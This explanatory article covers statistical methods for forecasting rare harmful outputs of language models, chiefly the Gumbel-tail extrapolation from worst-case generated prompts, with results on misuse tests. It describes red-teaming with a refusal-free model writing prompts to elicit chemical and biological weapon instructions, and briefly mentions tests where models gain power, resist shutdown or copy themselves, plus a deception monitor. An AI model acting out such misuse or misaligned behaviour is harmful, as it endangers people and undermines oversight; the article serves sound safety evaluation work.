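# Estimating how often an AI model does rare harm by sampling from learned input generators

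## What is being estimated, and why ordinary testing misses it

Rare-harm estimation is the attempt to estimate how often an AI model will produce a harmful output in real use, when that output is too rare to appear in ordinary testing. The difficulty is mostly that tests cover far fewer prompts than deployment does. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that evaluation sets for language models typically hold hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models process billions a day. A behaviour that appears once in a million answers will probably not appear in testing but will almost certainly reach users.

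One response is to have a second model, a learned input generator, write many test prompts. The tester measures how close each prompt comes to causing harm, then extrapolates from the pattern among the worst prompts to the number of prompts expected in deployment. Whether this works depends on what the tester is estimating.

### The rate and what it depends on

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, write the quantity as

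$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\,C(M(x))=1\,].$$

Here $M$ is the target model, meaning the model under test. $\mathcal{D}$ is a distribution of prompts, which gives the probability that each possible prompt arrives. $C$ is the grader, a rule or another model that returns 1 if an output shows the harmful behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The deployment distribution, the mix of prompts that real users will send, is the one that ultimately matters.

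Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the rate depends on the prompts and the scoring rule as well as the model. For example, which of two models looks worse can depend on how failure is defined. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares three nested definitions: harmful answers only, harmful answers plus non-refusals, and all of these plus gibberish. GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.10% of its answers. Gemma produced essentially none, but it failed to refuse 14.14% of the time.

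The rarer the harm, the more the grader's mistakes matter. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 100,000 and the grader wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless answers. It will then raise about a hundred false alarms for every real case, and the measured rate will mostly reflect the grader's errors. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI acknowledge a version of this limit in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, where they state that their rates refer to the outputs of fixed grading procedures, which they validated but which may be imperfect.

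### Two sources of chance

Chance enters twice. A user happens to send one prompt and not another, and the model, which normally picks its words partly at random, happens to give one answer and not another. Jones and colleagues separate the two with the elicitation probability, which is the probability that one sampled answer to a fixed prompt $x$ shows the behaviour:

$$p(x)=\Pr_{o\sim M(x)}\,[\,C(o)=1\,].$$

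The overall rate is the average of $p(x)$ over the prompts in $\mathcal{D}$, and very different models can have the same average. One model might have a 1 in 100,000 chance of giving a harmful answer to any prompt, while another always gives one to a single prompt in 100,000 and never to the rest. Each would give about ten harmful answers in a million uses. A tester could find the fault in the first model by repeating any prompt enough times, but repetition would expose the fault in the second only if the test set already included a prompt that triggers it.

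Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* how much harm a test can miss when it checks only one answer per prompt. They gave five safety-trained models 313 plainly harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When the team sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74.0% got at least one. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

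Some of that rise could be grader error, since a judge that wrongly flags one answer in 10,000 would by itself mark about 63% of the requests. Grader error is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because the same judge marked far fewer requests for Olmo. All the requests were harmful, so the percentages describe how the models handle harmful requests, not how often harm occurs in ordinary traffic.

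The split has a standard mathematical form. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides the variance of a model's score into the part that comes from which questions the test contains and the part that comes from which answers the model happens to give:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A]=\mathrm{Var}_x\big[\mathrm{E}_\epsilon[A]\big]+\mathrm{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big],$$

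where $A$ is the score on question $x$ and $\epsilon$ stands for the randomness in the answer. Averaging over many answers shrinks the answer part and leaves the question part alone. For rare harm, this means that a developer who samples the same 1,000 prompts a million times each will know those prompts very well and will have learned nothing about a kind of prompt missing from the set. Researchers can also switch one source off. Wu and Hilton had their models always give the most likely next word, so in their experiments only the prompt was random.

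### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a tester runs $n$ independent tests and sees no failure. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. To get an upper bound, the tester looks for the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p)\approx-3 \;\Rightarrow\; p\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

where the last step uses the fact that $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. So with no failures in $n$ tests, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug-safety specialists rely on it when a trial turns up no case of some side effect, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes. Kaur applies the same reasoning to AI tests: no harmful outputs on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, another public benchmark, leaves open any rate up to 0.57%,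 or about 1 in 174.

If the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, a thousand tests have about a 1% chance of showing at least one failure ($1-0.99999^{1000}\approx0.00995$), but a million uses of the released model will produce about ten failures. The table shows the same calculation for larger tests.

| Independent tests | Chance of seeing at least one failure at a true rate of 1 in 100,000 | 95% upper bound if none appears |
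|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 1 in 333 |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 1 in 3,333 |
| 100,000 | 63.2% | 1 in 33,333 |
| 300,000 | 95.0% | 1 in 100,000 |

Even 300,000 tests without a failure give only an upper bound on the failure rate. To estimate the rate itself with a typical error of 10% of its value, a tester needs to see about a hundred failures, which takes ten million tests if the rate is 1 in 100,000.

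Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) ran into this problem with a small coding task in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They trained a model to write code that compares secret tokens without leaking information through the code's running time, then counted how often it wrote the insecure comparison anyway. Two thousand attempts typically produced no failures from either the original model or the retrained one, so they could not show whether the training had helped. Settling the question by direct counting took a few hundred thousand attempts in total.

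Ordinary testing is still useful when harm is common enough. If harm occurs once in a hundred answers, Kaur calculates that 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of missing it under 5%. Ordinary testing can also work at lower rates if the developer runs enough tests. Reichherzer and colleagues cite OpenAI, which ran a deception monitor over its o1 model's answers to 100,000 synthetic prompts and reported that it flagged 0.17% of them. That is about 170 answers, which is enough for a decent estimate. Ordinary testing fails when the rate is well below one over the number of tests a developer can run. Wu and Hilton note that the sample average is then almost always zero, and a zero result is no help in distinguishing a rate of $10^{-10}$ from a rate of $10^{-20}$.

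The $3/n$ bound also assumes that the prompts are independent. Benchmark prompts often come in families of paraphrases, and if one prompt in a family is safe, the others probably are too. Kaur uses a standard correction, dividing $n$ by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the average family size and $\rho$ is the correlation within a family. With 25 prompts to a family and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so a thousand prompts are worth about 290 independent ones. Kaur calls this a first-order approximation, but clustering always makes a test with no harmful outputs more likely at any given rate of harm.

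### Learned generators, and the gap they open

A learned input generator is a model that produces synthetic prompts for testing another model. The simplest kind is an off-the-shelf language model given an instruction. Jones and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. They asked it, in roughly these terms, to write queries that would get a model to explain how to make chlorine gas, and sampled 100,000 queries.

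A developer with records of real conversations can instead fine-tune a model on them, so that it learns to write as users do. Developers can also train simulators that play the user through a whole conversation. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) explains that these are needed because a test over several turns requires somebody to set a goal, supply context and react to what the system does. Prompted models tend to drift from the goal or character they were given. According to *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026), this is why some researchers now train simulators specifically to keep track of a goal or stay in character.

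Testers use generated prompts partly because people write slowly, while a generator can produce 100,000 prompts automatically. Privacy also limits the use of real prompts. In their study of ChatGPT traffic, Williams and colleagues used only conversations from users who allow their data to improve models, removed identifying details, and left out temporary chats, enterprise accounts and traffic from outside programs that call the model. An outside auditor usually has no access to private logs, and a new product has no logs yet.

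The drawback is that the tester now samples from the generator's distribution, $Q$, instead of the deployment distribution, $P$. The $3/n$ bound applies to the rate under $Q$. Kaur shows that without some assumption linking the two, finding no failures under $Q$ places no upper limit on the rate under $P$, because all the failures could come from prompts that users send constantly and the generator almost never writes. In a milder case, users send a dangerous kind of prompt ten times as often as the generator writes it. If all the harm comes from that kind of prompt, the estimate is ten times too low, and a larger sample only makes the tester more confident in the wrong number. The estimate can also be too high. If the generator is instructed to write attacks, the measured rate of harm will be far higher than the rate ordinary users would encounter.

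Jones and colleagues set the problem aside by assuming that evaluation prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. That is a fair way to isolate the effect of scale, but the assumption still needs checking, and the checks so far are not reassuring. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with human participants from four countries on retail support tasks. An agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer, and agents failed in different ways with simulated customers than with human participants. The study measured task success, not rare harm, but if the choice of generator can shift a common outcome by up to 9 points, there is little reason to trust a generator to estimate the rate of an outcome that occurs once in 100,000 times.

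### The statistics of the worst cases

Elicitation probabilities are useful even when a test finds no failures. A prompt with a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm and a prompt with a 1 in a billion chance will both usually return a harmless answer, but the tester can in principle measure the difference. The prompts in a test set with no failures can therefore still be ranked from worst to best, and the spacing between their probabilities gives information about what a larger set would contain.

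The survival function $S(t)$ of a quantity is the probability that it exceeds $t$. Inverting this function gives the quantile $Q(n)$, the value that only a fraction $1/n$ of prompts exceed, so $S(Q(n))=1/n$. Among 100,000 random prompts, about one should lie above $Q(100{,}000)$. A tester with 1,000 prompts can't observe that value directly and has to extrapolate to it.

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample and how they grow as the sample does. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, compare its role to that of the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many draws tend towards a bell curve whatever the draws looked like. Something similar holds for maxima. If the largest of $n$ draws settles into a stable shape at all, after suitable shifting and rescaling,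 that shape belongs to a single family with a parameter $\gamma$. The same $\gamma$ governs how far values overshoot a high threshold $u$. For most well-known distributions the overshoot approximately follows the generalized Pareto distribution:

$$\Pr(X>u+y\mid X>u)\approx\Big(1+\gamma\frac{y}{\sigma}\Big)^{-1/\gamma},$$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale and the right-hand side becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$ when $\gamma=0$. The sign of $\gamma$ sorts tails into three types:

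- If $\gamma<0$ the tail is bounded: there is a ceiling that no value passes.
- If $\gamma=0$ the tail is exponential-like, and each further step of fixed size cuts the remaining probability by the same factor. The matching limit for maxima is the Gumbel distribution.
- If $\gamma>0$ the tail is heavy, and very large values stay plausible far out.

The type matters a great deal for extrapolation. Suppose a tester wants the value that one in a hundred of the prompts above the threshold will exceed. The formula puts that value $1.8\sigma$ above the threshold if $\gamma=-0.5$, $4.6\sigma$ above it if $\gamma=0$, and $18\sigma$ above it if $\gamma=0.5$. Raw elicitation probabilities cannot exceed 1, so Jones and colleagues convert them to a score with no upper limit before fitting a line to the tail. Engelke and colleagues state that any guarantee about a region without data needs an assumption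 from outside the data. Extreme value theory supplies a mild assumption of this kind.

Importance sampling gets at rare events differently, by making them common and then correcting for having done so. The tester draws prompts from a new distribution $q$, in which failures are frequent, and gives each failure a weight equal to how much less likely its prompt was under the original distribution $p$. In Wu and Hilton's form, with $C$ as the grader,

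$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[C(M(x))=1]=\mathrm{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,C(M(x))\right].$$

Suppose one prompt causes all the harm and makes up 1 in 100,000 of the original mix. If $q$ produces that prompt half the time, 1,000 draws will contain about 500 failures. Each failure gets a weight of $0.00001/0.5=0.00002$, so the weighted average over all 1,000 draws is about 1 in 100,000. Angell and colleagues apply the same identity to answers, sampling them from a deliberately unsafe version of the target model. In both cases, the tester must be able to compute the probability of every sample under both $p$ and $q$. $q$ must also give some chance to every failure that $p$ allows, because the estimate leaves out any failure that $q$ can't produce.

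## How a forecast from the worst prompts is made

Importance sampling has to produce the failures it counts, but Jones and colleagues use a method that can work without a single failure. It relies on elicitation probabilities continuing to climb in deployment as they do among the worst few test prompts. They compare this to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold the water is further down. Many lakes have a depth at which the temperature suddenly drops, and the method could similarly miss a sudden change in the pattern of elicitation probabilities.

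They call the procedure the Gumbel-tail method. It has six steps:

1. Draw $m$ prompts from the generator.
2. Measure the elicitation probability $p$ of each prompt.
3. Convert each $p$ to a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$, using natural logarithms.
4. Rank the scores and keep the ten highest.
5. Fit a straight line between those ten scores and the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed each one.
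6. Extend the line to $n$, the number of prompts expected in deployment, which is much larger than $m$.

### Fitting the line

Step 2 takes the most computation, because estimating a small $p$ by sampling requires many answers. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues instead computed the probability that the model would give one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. Angell and colleagues point out that this is only a proxy for the probability of harm. It leaves out every answer that gives the same information in different words.

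The score in step 3 is $-\log(-\log p)$, which can be any number, positive or negative, and rises with $p$. The inner quantity, $-\log p$, is zero when harm is certain and grows without limit as $p$ shrinks, so its logarithm can take any value. A probability of 0.0001 has a score of −2.22, 0.001 has −1.93, and 0.5 has 0.37.

Step 5 needs an estimate of the survival probability $S$ at each of the ten scores, meaning the share of all possible prompts that would score higher. The usual choice is $1/(m+1)$ for the highest score, $2/(m+1)$ for the second highest, and so on. Jones and colleagues do not state their choice, but Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, report that this rule matches the points in the original figure. Ordinary least squares then gives the line

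$$\log S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b,$$

where $a$ is negative because fewer prompts exceed a higher score.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts. The worst has $p=0.001$, the tenth worst has $p=0.0001$, and the eight in between fall on the line that joins them. The worst prompt stands for the 1-in-1,000 level and the tenth worst for the 1-in-100 level. From the tenth worst to the worst, $\log S$ falls by 2.303 (the natural logarithm of 10) while the score rises by 0.288, so $a\approx-8.00$ and $b\approx-22.38$. If the model answered each of these ten prompts once, the chance of at least one harmful answer would be about 0.3%, so an ordinary test would almost certainly find no harmful answers.

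Using only ten points keeps the fit to the extreme end of the distribution but makes it noisy. Schwarzer and Niekum write that more points usually reduce the noise but bring in less extreme prompts, where the relationship may curve. In one experiment they used the top 50 of 250 scores, because with fewer points even a perfectly straight tail gave large errors. With 1,000 prompts, the top ten cover one factor of ten in rarity, and a forecast for a million prompts extends that by three more factors of ten.

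### Extending the line

Let $Q_\psi(n)$ be the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds. The survival probability there is $1/n$, so

$$\log\frac1n=a\,Q_\psi(n)+b \;\Rightarrow\; -\log n-b=a\,Q_\psi(n) \;\Rightarrow\; Q_\psi(n)=-\frac{\log n+b}{a}.$$

Jones and colleagues print this formula with $-b$ instead of $+b$, which does not follow from the previous line of their derivation. Schwarzer and Niekum give the correct version. In the example, the correct formula forecasts $p\approx0.02$ for the worst of 100,000 prompts, while the version with $-b$ would give 0.99. The $-b$ is presumably a misprint, since forecasts made with it would have been far worse than the ones Jones and colleagues report.

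To get back to probabilities, undo the conversion. Since $-\log p=e^{-\psi}$, the elicitation probability $Q_p(n)$ that one prompt in $n$ exceeds satisfies

$$-\log Q_p(n)=e^{-Q_\psi(n)}=e^{b/a}\,n^{1/a}.$$

Because $a$ is negative, $-\log p$ falls as a power of $n$. Every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies $-\log p$ by the same factor, $r=10^{1/a}$.

In the example, the worst prompt in 100 has $-\ln p=9.21$ and the worst in 1,000 has $-\ln p=6.91$, so $r=3/4$. Multiplying by 3/4 for each further tenfold increase in prompts gives 5.18 at 10,000, 3.89 at 100,000 and 2.91 at a million. The forecast for the worst prompt is therefore $e^{-3.89}\approx0.02$ at 100,000 prompts and $e^{-2.91}\approx0.054$ at a million.

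The probability itself grows by a smaller factor at each step. It rises tenfold between 100 and 1,000 prompts, then 5.6-fold, 3.7-fold and 2.6-fold over the next three steps. A tester who assumed that the first tenfold rise would repeat at every step would forecast a probability of 0.1 at 100,000 prompts and certain harm at a million.

### Why the tail might be straight

The straight line comes from the Gumbel distribution, whose cumulative probability is $\exp(-e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta})$ for a location $\mu$ and a scale $\beta$. Write $\epsilon=e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}$, so that $S(x)=1-e^{-\epsilon}$. High in the tail $\epsilon$ is small and $1-e^{-\epsilon}\approx\epsilon$, which gives

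$$\log S(x)\approx-\frac{x}{\beta}+\frac{\mu}{\beta}.$$

This is a line with $a=-1/\beta$ and $b=\mu/\beta$. The approximation is off by half a percent at the 1-in-100 level and gets more accurate further into the tail.

The scores themselves don't have to follow a Gumbel distribution. It is enough that the highest score in a large group does. Suppose the highest of $k$ scores is Gumbel with location $\mu_k$ and scale $\beta$. The highest score is below $x$ only if all $k$ are, so

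$$(1-S(x))^k=\exp\!\big(-e^{-(x-\mu_k)/\beta}\big).$$

Taking logarithms of both sides, and using $\log(1-S)\approx-S$ for small $S$, gives

$$\log S(x)\approx-\frac{x-\mu_k}{\beta}-\log k,$$

which is again a straight line with slope $-1/\beta$.

Jones and colleagues offer a theorem and an analogy as reasons to expect the highest scores to behave like this.

The theorem is the Fisher–Tippett theorem, which Seifert (2023), in *Characterization of valid auxiliary functions for representations of extreme value distributions*, states formally. Where maxima settle into a stable shape, it leaves the bounded, Gumbel and heavy types of tail, but it does not determine which one applies to elicitation scores. It also allows the scale to change as the number of draws grows, whereas a line that stays straight all the way to deployment needs a constant scale. The condition for belonging to the Gumbel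 type makes this clear:

$$\frac{S(x+z\,h(x))}{S(x)}\to e^{-z}\quad\text{as } x \text{ moves out into the tail,}$$

where $h(x)$ is a local scale that can depend on $x$. For an exponential tail $h$ is constant and the line is straight. The bell curve is of the Gumbel type too, but Seifert gives its local scale as $1/x$, which is a third at three standard deviations above the mean and a fifth at five. A plot of $\log S$ for a bell curve therefore keeps bending downwards, and a line fitted at three standard deviations will forecast values that are too high at five. According to *Penultimate Analysis of the Conditional Multivariate Extremes Tail Model* (2019), slow convergence to the limiting type turns small errors in a fit into biased extrapolations. So the theorem is a good reason to trust a line slightly beyond the data, but not over several more factors of ten.

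Jones and colleagues compare the Gumbel-tail method with a baseline that assumes the scores follow a bell curve. They fit the curve using the mean and standard deviation of all $m$ scores, then calculate the expected highest score among $n$ draws. They call this the log-normal method, because $-\log p$ has a log-normal distribution when $\psi$ follows a bell curve. The Gumbel-tail method instead extrapolates from only the worst ten prompts.

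The two shapes can give very different forecasts. A bell curve drawn through the two points in the example, at the 1-in-100 and 1-in-1,000 levels, gives 0.012 at 100,000 prompts and 0.025 at a million, while the straight line gives 0.021 and 0.054. The bell curve forecasts that about 1 in $5\times10^{19}$ prompts cause harm more than half the time, and the line forecasts about 1 in $10^{11}$. Both shapes are of the Gumbel type, so a tester can't use the theorem to choose between them.

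The analogy is with training language models. A model's training loss is the average of $-\log p$ over the text it has to predict, and researchers have found that the logarithm of this loss falls roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the computation used. Jones and colleagues suggest that picking the worst of $n$ prompts is also a kind of optimisation, in which each extra prompt acts like an extra training step, so $-\log p$ for the worst prompt might fall in the same way. They present this as intuition, not proof. An important difference is that training steps build on one another, while random prompts are drawn independently. The case for the straight line therefore rests mostly on how straight the measured tails look and how accurate the forecasts are.

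Extending the line also assumes that the scores never level off below $p=1$. This would mean that enough prompts from the generator would eventually include one that causes harm almost every time. If no prompt could push the target model above $p=0.3$, the scores would have a ceiling and the line would eventually rise above it.

Schwarzer and Niekum reduce the requirements to two. The tail must stay nearly straight out to the size of the deployment, and the test set must include the kinds of prompt that will be worst in deployment. If the test set misses a rare kind of attack, the line will describe only the other prompts, and the forecast may be far too low.

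### Three measures of risk

Jones and colleagues use the fitted tail to forecast three quantities. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among $n$ deployment prompts:

$$W(n)=\max_{1\le i\le n}p(x_i).$$

Its forecast is $Q_p(n)$, the value on the line at $n$. The true worst-query risk depends on which prompts happen to arrive, so it will vary around the forecast even if the line is exactly right. Angell and colleagues write the chance that it exceeds a threshold $\tau$ as

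$$\Pr[W(n)>\tau]=1-\big(1-\Pr[p(x)>\tau]\big)^n.$$

At $\tau=Q_p(n)$, the probability inside the brackets is $1/n$ and the whole expression is about 0.63, so the worst prompt will exceed a perfect forecast about 63% of the time. In the example, the forecast for 100,000 prompts is 0.02, and the worst prompt's actual value would lie between 0.012 and 0.069 nine times out of ten.

Angell and colleagues apply the formula without fitting a line. They took 7,725 reworded versions of harmful requests, measured the share above each threshold in 30% of them, and used that share to approximate the worst-query risk in the other 70%. This works when the second set is only about twice the size of the first. If nothing in the first set exceeds a threshold, the measured share is zero, so the tester needs to fit the tail.

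The behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold:

$$F(\tau)=\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal D}[\,p(x)>\tau\,].$$

A threshold of 0.5 picks out prompts that cause harm more often than not, so this measure captures harm that a single prompt can produce routinely. To forecast it, find the number of prompts $n'$ at which the line reaches the threshold, so that $Q_p(n')=\tau$. The frequency is then $1/n'$. Putting the score for $\tau$ into the equation of the line gives the same answer directly:

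$$F(\tau)=e^{b}\,(-\log\tau)^{|a|}.$$

In the example, with $\tau=0.5$, this comes to about 1 in $10^{11}$.

The aggregate risk is the probability of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each of $n$ prompts once:

$$A(n)=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1-p(x_i)\big).$$

Every prompt contributes to this value, so no single point on the line gives it, and Jones and colleagues forecast it by simulation. For each of the $n$ prompts, they draw a random number between 0 and 1 and look up the elicitation probability at that position in the ranking, where 0.5 means the median prompt. They use the measured values for positions below $1-1/m$ and the line for positions above it.

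The aggregate risk can be high even when every individual prompt looks fairly safe. In the example, the fitted tail gives prompts beyond the 1-in-1,000 level a mean elicitation probability of about 0.003. A deployment of 100,000 prompts would contain about 100 such prompts, which together would produce 0.3 harmful answers on average. These prompts alone make the aggregate risk about $1-e^{-0.3}$, or 26%. With a million prompts, this group would produce 3 harmful answers on average, and the aggregate risk would be at least 95%, although the forecast elicitation probability for the worst single prompt is only 0.054.

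### Why the frequency is so sensitive

If the tenth-worst prompt had $p=0.00005$ instead of 0.0001, and the worst still had $p=0.001$, the line of score against the logarithm of $n$ would be slightly steeper. The factor $r$ would be 0.70 instead of 0.75.

| Number of prompts | Forecast for the worst prompt, $r=0.75$ | Forecast for the worst prompt, $r=0.70$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
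| 100,000 | 0.021 | 0.034 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.054 | 0.094 |
| $10^9$ | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| $10^{11}$ | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The forecast for a million prompts less than doubles, from 0.054 to 0.094, but the frequency of prompts with $p$ above 0.5 rises about 35-fold, from about 1 in $10^{11}$ to about 1 in $3\times10^9$.

The tester reads the line in a different direction for each forecast. The worst-query risk is the height of the line at a fixed number of prompts, whereas the behaviour frequency comes from the number of prompts needed to reach a fixed height. The line is shallow: a tenfold increase in prompts raises the score by only about 0.3. A small difference in height therefore corresponds to a large difference in the number of prompts. At $10^{11}$ prompts the two lines give fairly close values, 0.50 and 0.67, but the higher line had already passed 0.50 at about $3\times10^9$ prompts.

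The same point follows from counting the tenfold steps between 1,000 prompts and the threshold. The quantity $-\ln p$ has to fall from 6.91 to 0.693, which takes

$$k=\frac{\ln(6.91/0.693)}{\ln(1/r)}$$

steps. That is 8.0 steps when $r=0.75$ and 6.4 when $r=0.70$. The difference is about a fifth of the total, but $k$ is an exponent, so 1.5 fewer steps means a frequency 35 times higher. A threshold closer to the data is much less sensitive. For prompts with $p$ above 0.01, the same change in $r$ not quite doubles the frequency.

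A shift from 0.75 to 0.70 could easily come from chance. It corresponds to a 24% change in how fast the score grows with the logarithm of $n$. Even if the tail is perfectly straight, the best unbiased estimate of that growth rate from ten points has a standard error of about a third of its value. Two developers who tested the same model on different random sets of 1,000 prompts could therefore get 0.75 and 0.70, or values further apart.

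The fit also forecasts too much risk on average when the tail is straight. Schwarzer and Niekum trace this to the survival probabilities in step 5. The rule assigns the worst of 1,000 prompts a probability of 1 in 1,000, but its average on the logarithmic scale is closer to 1 in 1,800. For the tenth worst, the rule assigns 1 in 100 and the average is about 1 in 105, so the error there is small. The top score is therefore usually too high for its assigned position, which makes the fitted line climb too fast. Different survival estimates can remove this average error, though not the variation between test sets. Schwarzer and Niekum warn against keeping the error as a safety margin, because its size depends on the shape of the model's tail and on how far the forecast extends.

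## How accurate forecasts from 100,000 model-written prompts were

Jones and colleagues tested the Gumbel-tail method by generating about 100,000 prompts for each set of tests, making forecasts from a few hundred of them, and comparing the forecasts with measurements on the rest. They studied misuse, where a user tries to get dangerous instructions, and misaligned actions, where a model chooses to gain power, resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere.

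### How the misuse tests worked

The misuse tests covered 19 dangerous substances, ten chemical and nine biological. The version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts for each one. Jones and colleagues instructed it to write specific, detailed prompts that would lead a model to the answer without hinting at it. They then removed every prompt containing a keyword from the answer, to imitate an attacker who doesn't yet have the information. This filter also excludes attackers who already know part of the answer, and their prompts might well be more effective.

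The team used three stand-ins for harm. Most tests used the probability that the model would reply with one fixed harmful sentence. Others used the probability of the keyword alone, assuming the model had already written the words leading up to it. That probability is higher, but an attacker can exploit it only by writing the start of the model's answer. A smaller test sampled whole answers and measured the share that contained the keyword. This comes closest to measuring harm, though a refusal that mentioned the keyword would count too.

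The target models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, which had not been trained as assistants. The team drew evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and "deployments" of 10,000 to 90,000 from the same pool of generated prompts. To get several forecasts from one pool, they split it into as many separate pairs of evaluation set and deployment as would fit. A pool of 100,000 prompts gives nine pairs when each deployment has 10,000, but only one when the deployment has 50,000 or more.

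### Results for misuse

Jones and colleagues mainly report the gap between the base-10 logarithms of the forecast and the measured value, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low. The table compares the Gumbel-tail method with the log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the evaluation scores.

| Misuse forecast | Mean log error, Gumbel-tail | Mean log error, log-normal | The same errors as factors |
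|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 | About 50 against 240 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 | 6 to 7 against 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 | About 20 against 330 |

The Gumbel-tail method did better on all three measures, but its average error, a factor of 50, is still large. If the worst prompt had a 1 in 1 million chance of producing the harmful sentence, a forecast with that error would put the chance at either 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 50 million. An attacker who sent the prompt 100,000 times would get about five harmful answers if the higher forecast were right, and almost certainly none if the lower one were.

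Most forecasts were better than this average suggests, and a minority were much worse. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the measured worst-query risk 72% of the time. Even if all of those forecasts had been off by the full factor of ten, the other 28% would need a typical error of more than 2,000-fold to bring the mean up to 1.7. Some of those large errors may not matter in practice. For example, a forecast of one in a billion when the truth is one in a trillion counts as an error of 3, although both risks are negligible for a deployment of 90,000 prompts. The mean absolute errors, which are differences between probabilities, were all below 0.02, mostly because the probabilities themselves were small.

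In their summary for Anthropic's website, Jones and colleagues report a more favourable result, with 86% of misuse forecasts within a factor of ten. This figure covers only forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, and evaluation sets of that size gave better results than small ones. Averaged over all deployment sizes, the Gumbel-tail error fell from about 2.0 with 100 evaluation prompts to 1.3 with 1,000, while the log-normal error fell only from 2.4 to 2.3. The team suggest that a larger sample is more likely to reach the part of the tail where the straight line holds.

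The effect of deployment size is less clear. Jones and colleagues write that both methods get worse as the deployment grows, but their detailed results don't show this consistently for the Gumbel-tail method. With 1,000 evaluation prompts, its error was 1.29 for a deployment of 10,000 and 1.21 for one of 90,000. The results for large deployments come from only one pair of sets for each substance and model, so the difference could be due to chance.

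For safety, underestimating risk is worse than overestimating it, because a developer may then release a model that seems safer than it is. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time and the log-normal method 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues say that an unbiased method would underestimate half the time. But a perfect Gumbel-tail forecast would underestimate about 63% of the time. The Gumbel-tail method therefore leans towards overestimation more than the comparison with 50% suggests, as expected from the upward bias in its fit.

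#### Behaviour frequency

To forecast how many prompts routinely cause harm, the team switched to keyword probabilities, because the probability of a whole sentence is usually too low to pass a threshold such as 0.5. They used thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 and drew 1,000 random evaluation sets for each substance. They made a forecast only when the true share of prompts above the threshold was less than $1/m$, so that an evaluation set of $m$ prompts would contain fewer than one such prompt on average.

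As the evaluation set grew from 100 prompts to 1,000, the Gumbel-tail error fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.76, while the log-normal error rose from 3.3 to 4.0. More data probably made the log-normal method's bell curve fit ordinary prompts more precisely, which doesn't help if the worst prompts follow a different pattern. Jones and colleagues say the log-normal error is much larger because the method underestimates the worst probabilities, and this measure magnifies those underestimates.

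Much of the Gumbel-tail error came from chance. When the team averaged the forecasts from all the random evaluation sets on a logarithmic scale, the error fell to about 0.38. A developer with only one evaluation set can't do this and should expect the larger error.

An average error of 0.76 was easier to achieve because the range of possible answers was narrow. With a pool of about 100,000 prompts, the team could not measure a frequency below about 1 in 100,000. With 1,000 evaluation prompts, they made forecasts only for frequencies below 1 in 1,000. Someone who knew these limits and always guessed 1 in 10,000 would never be wrong by more than a factor of ten. If the true values were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, that guess would have an average error of 0.5, lower than the method's 0.76. The Gumbel-tail forecasts did not use the limits, so their accuracy is still evidence that the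 worst evaluation prompts carry useful information. But the tests included no frequencies of one in ten million or one in a billion, where the forecasts are most sensitive to the slope.

#### Aggregate risk

To test forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful answer, the team simulated deployments of 10,000 to 500,000 prompts, running ten simulations for each combination of evaluation and deployment size. With forecasts made from 1,000 evaluation prompts, the Gumbel-tail error rose slowly, from 1.14 for deployments of 10,000 prompts to 1.36 for deployments of 500,000.

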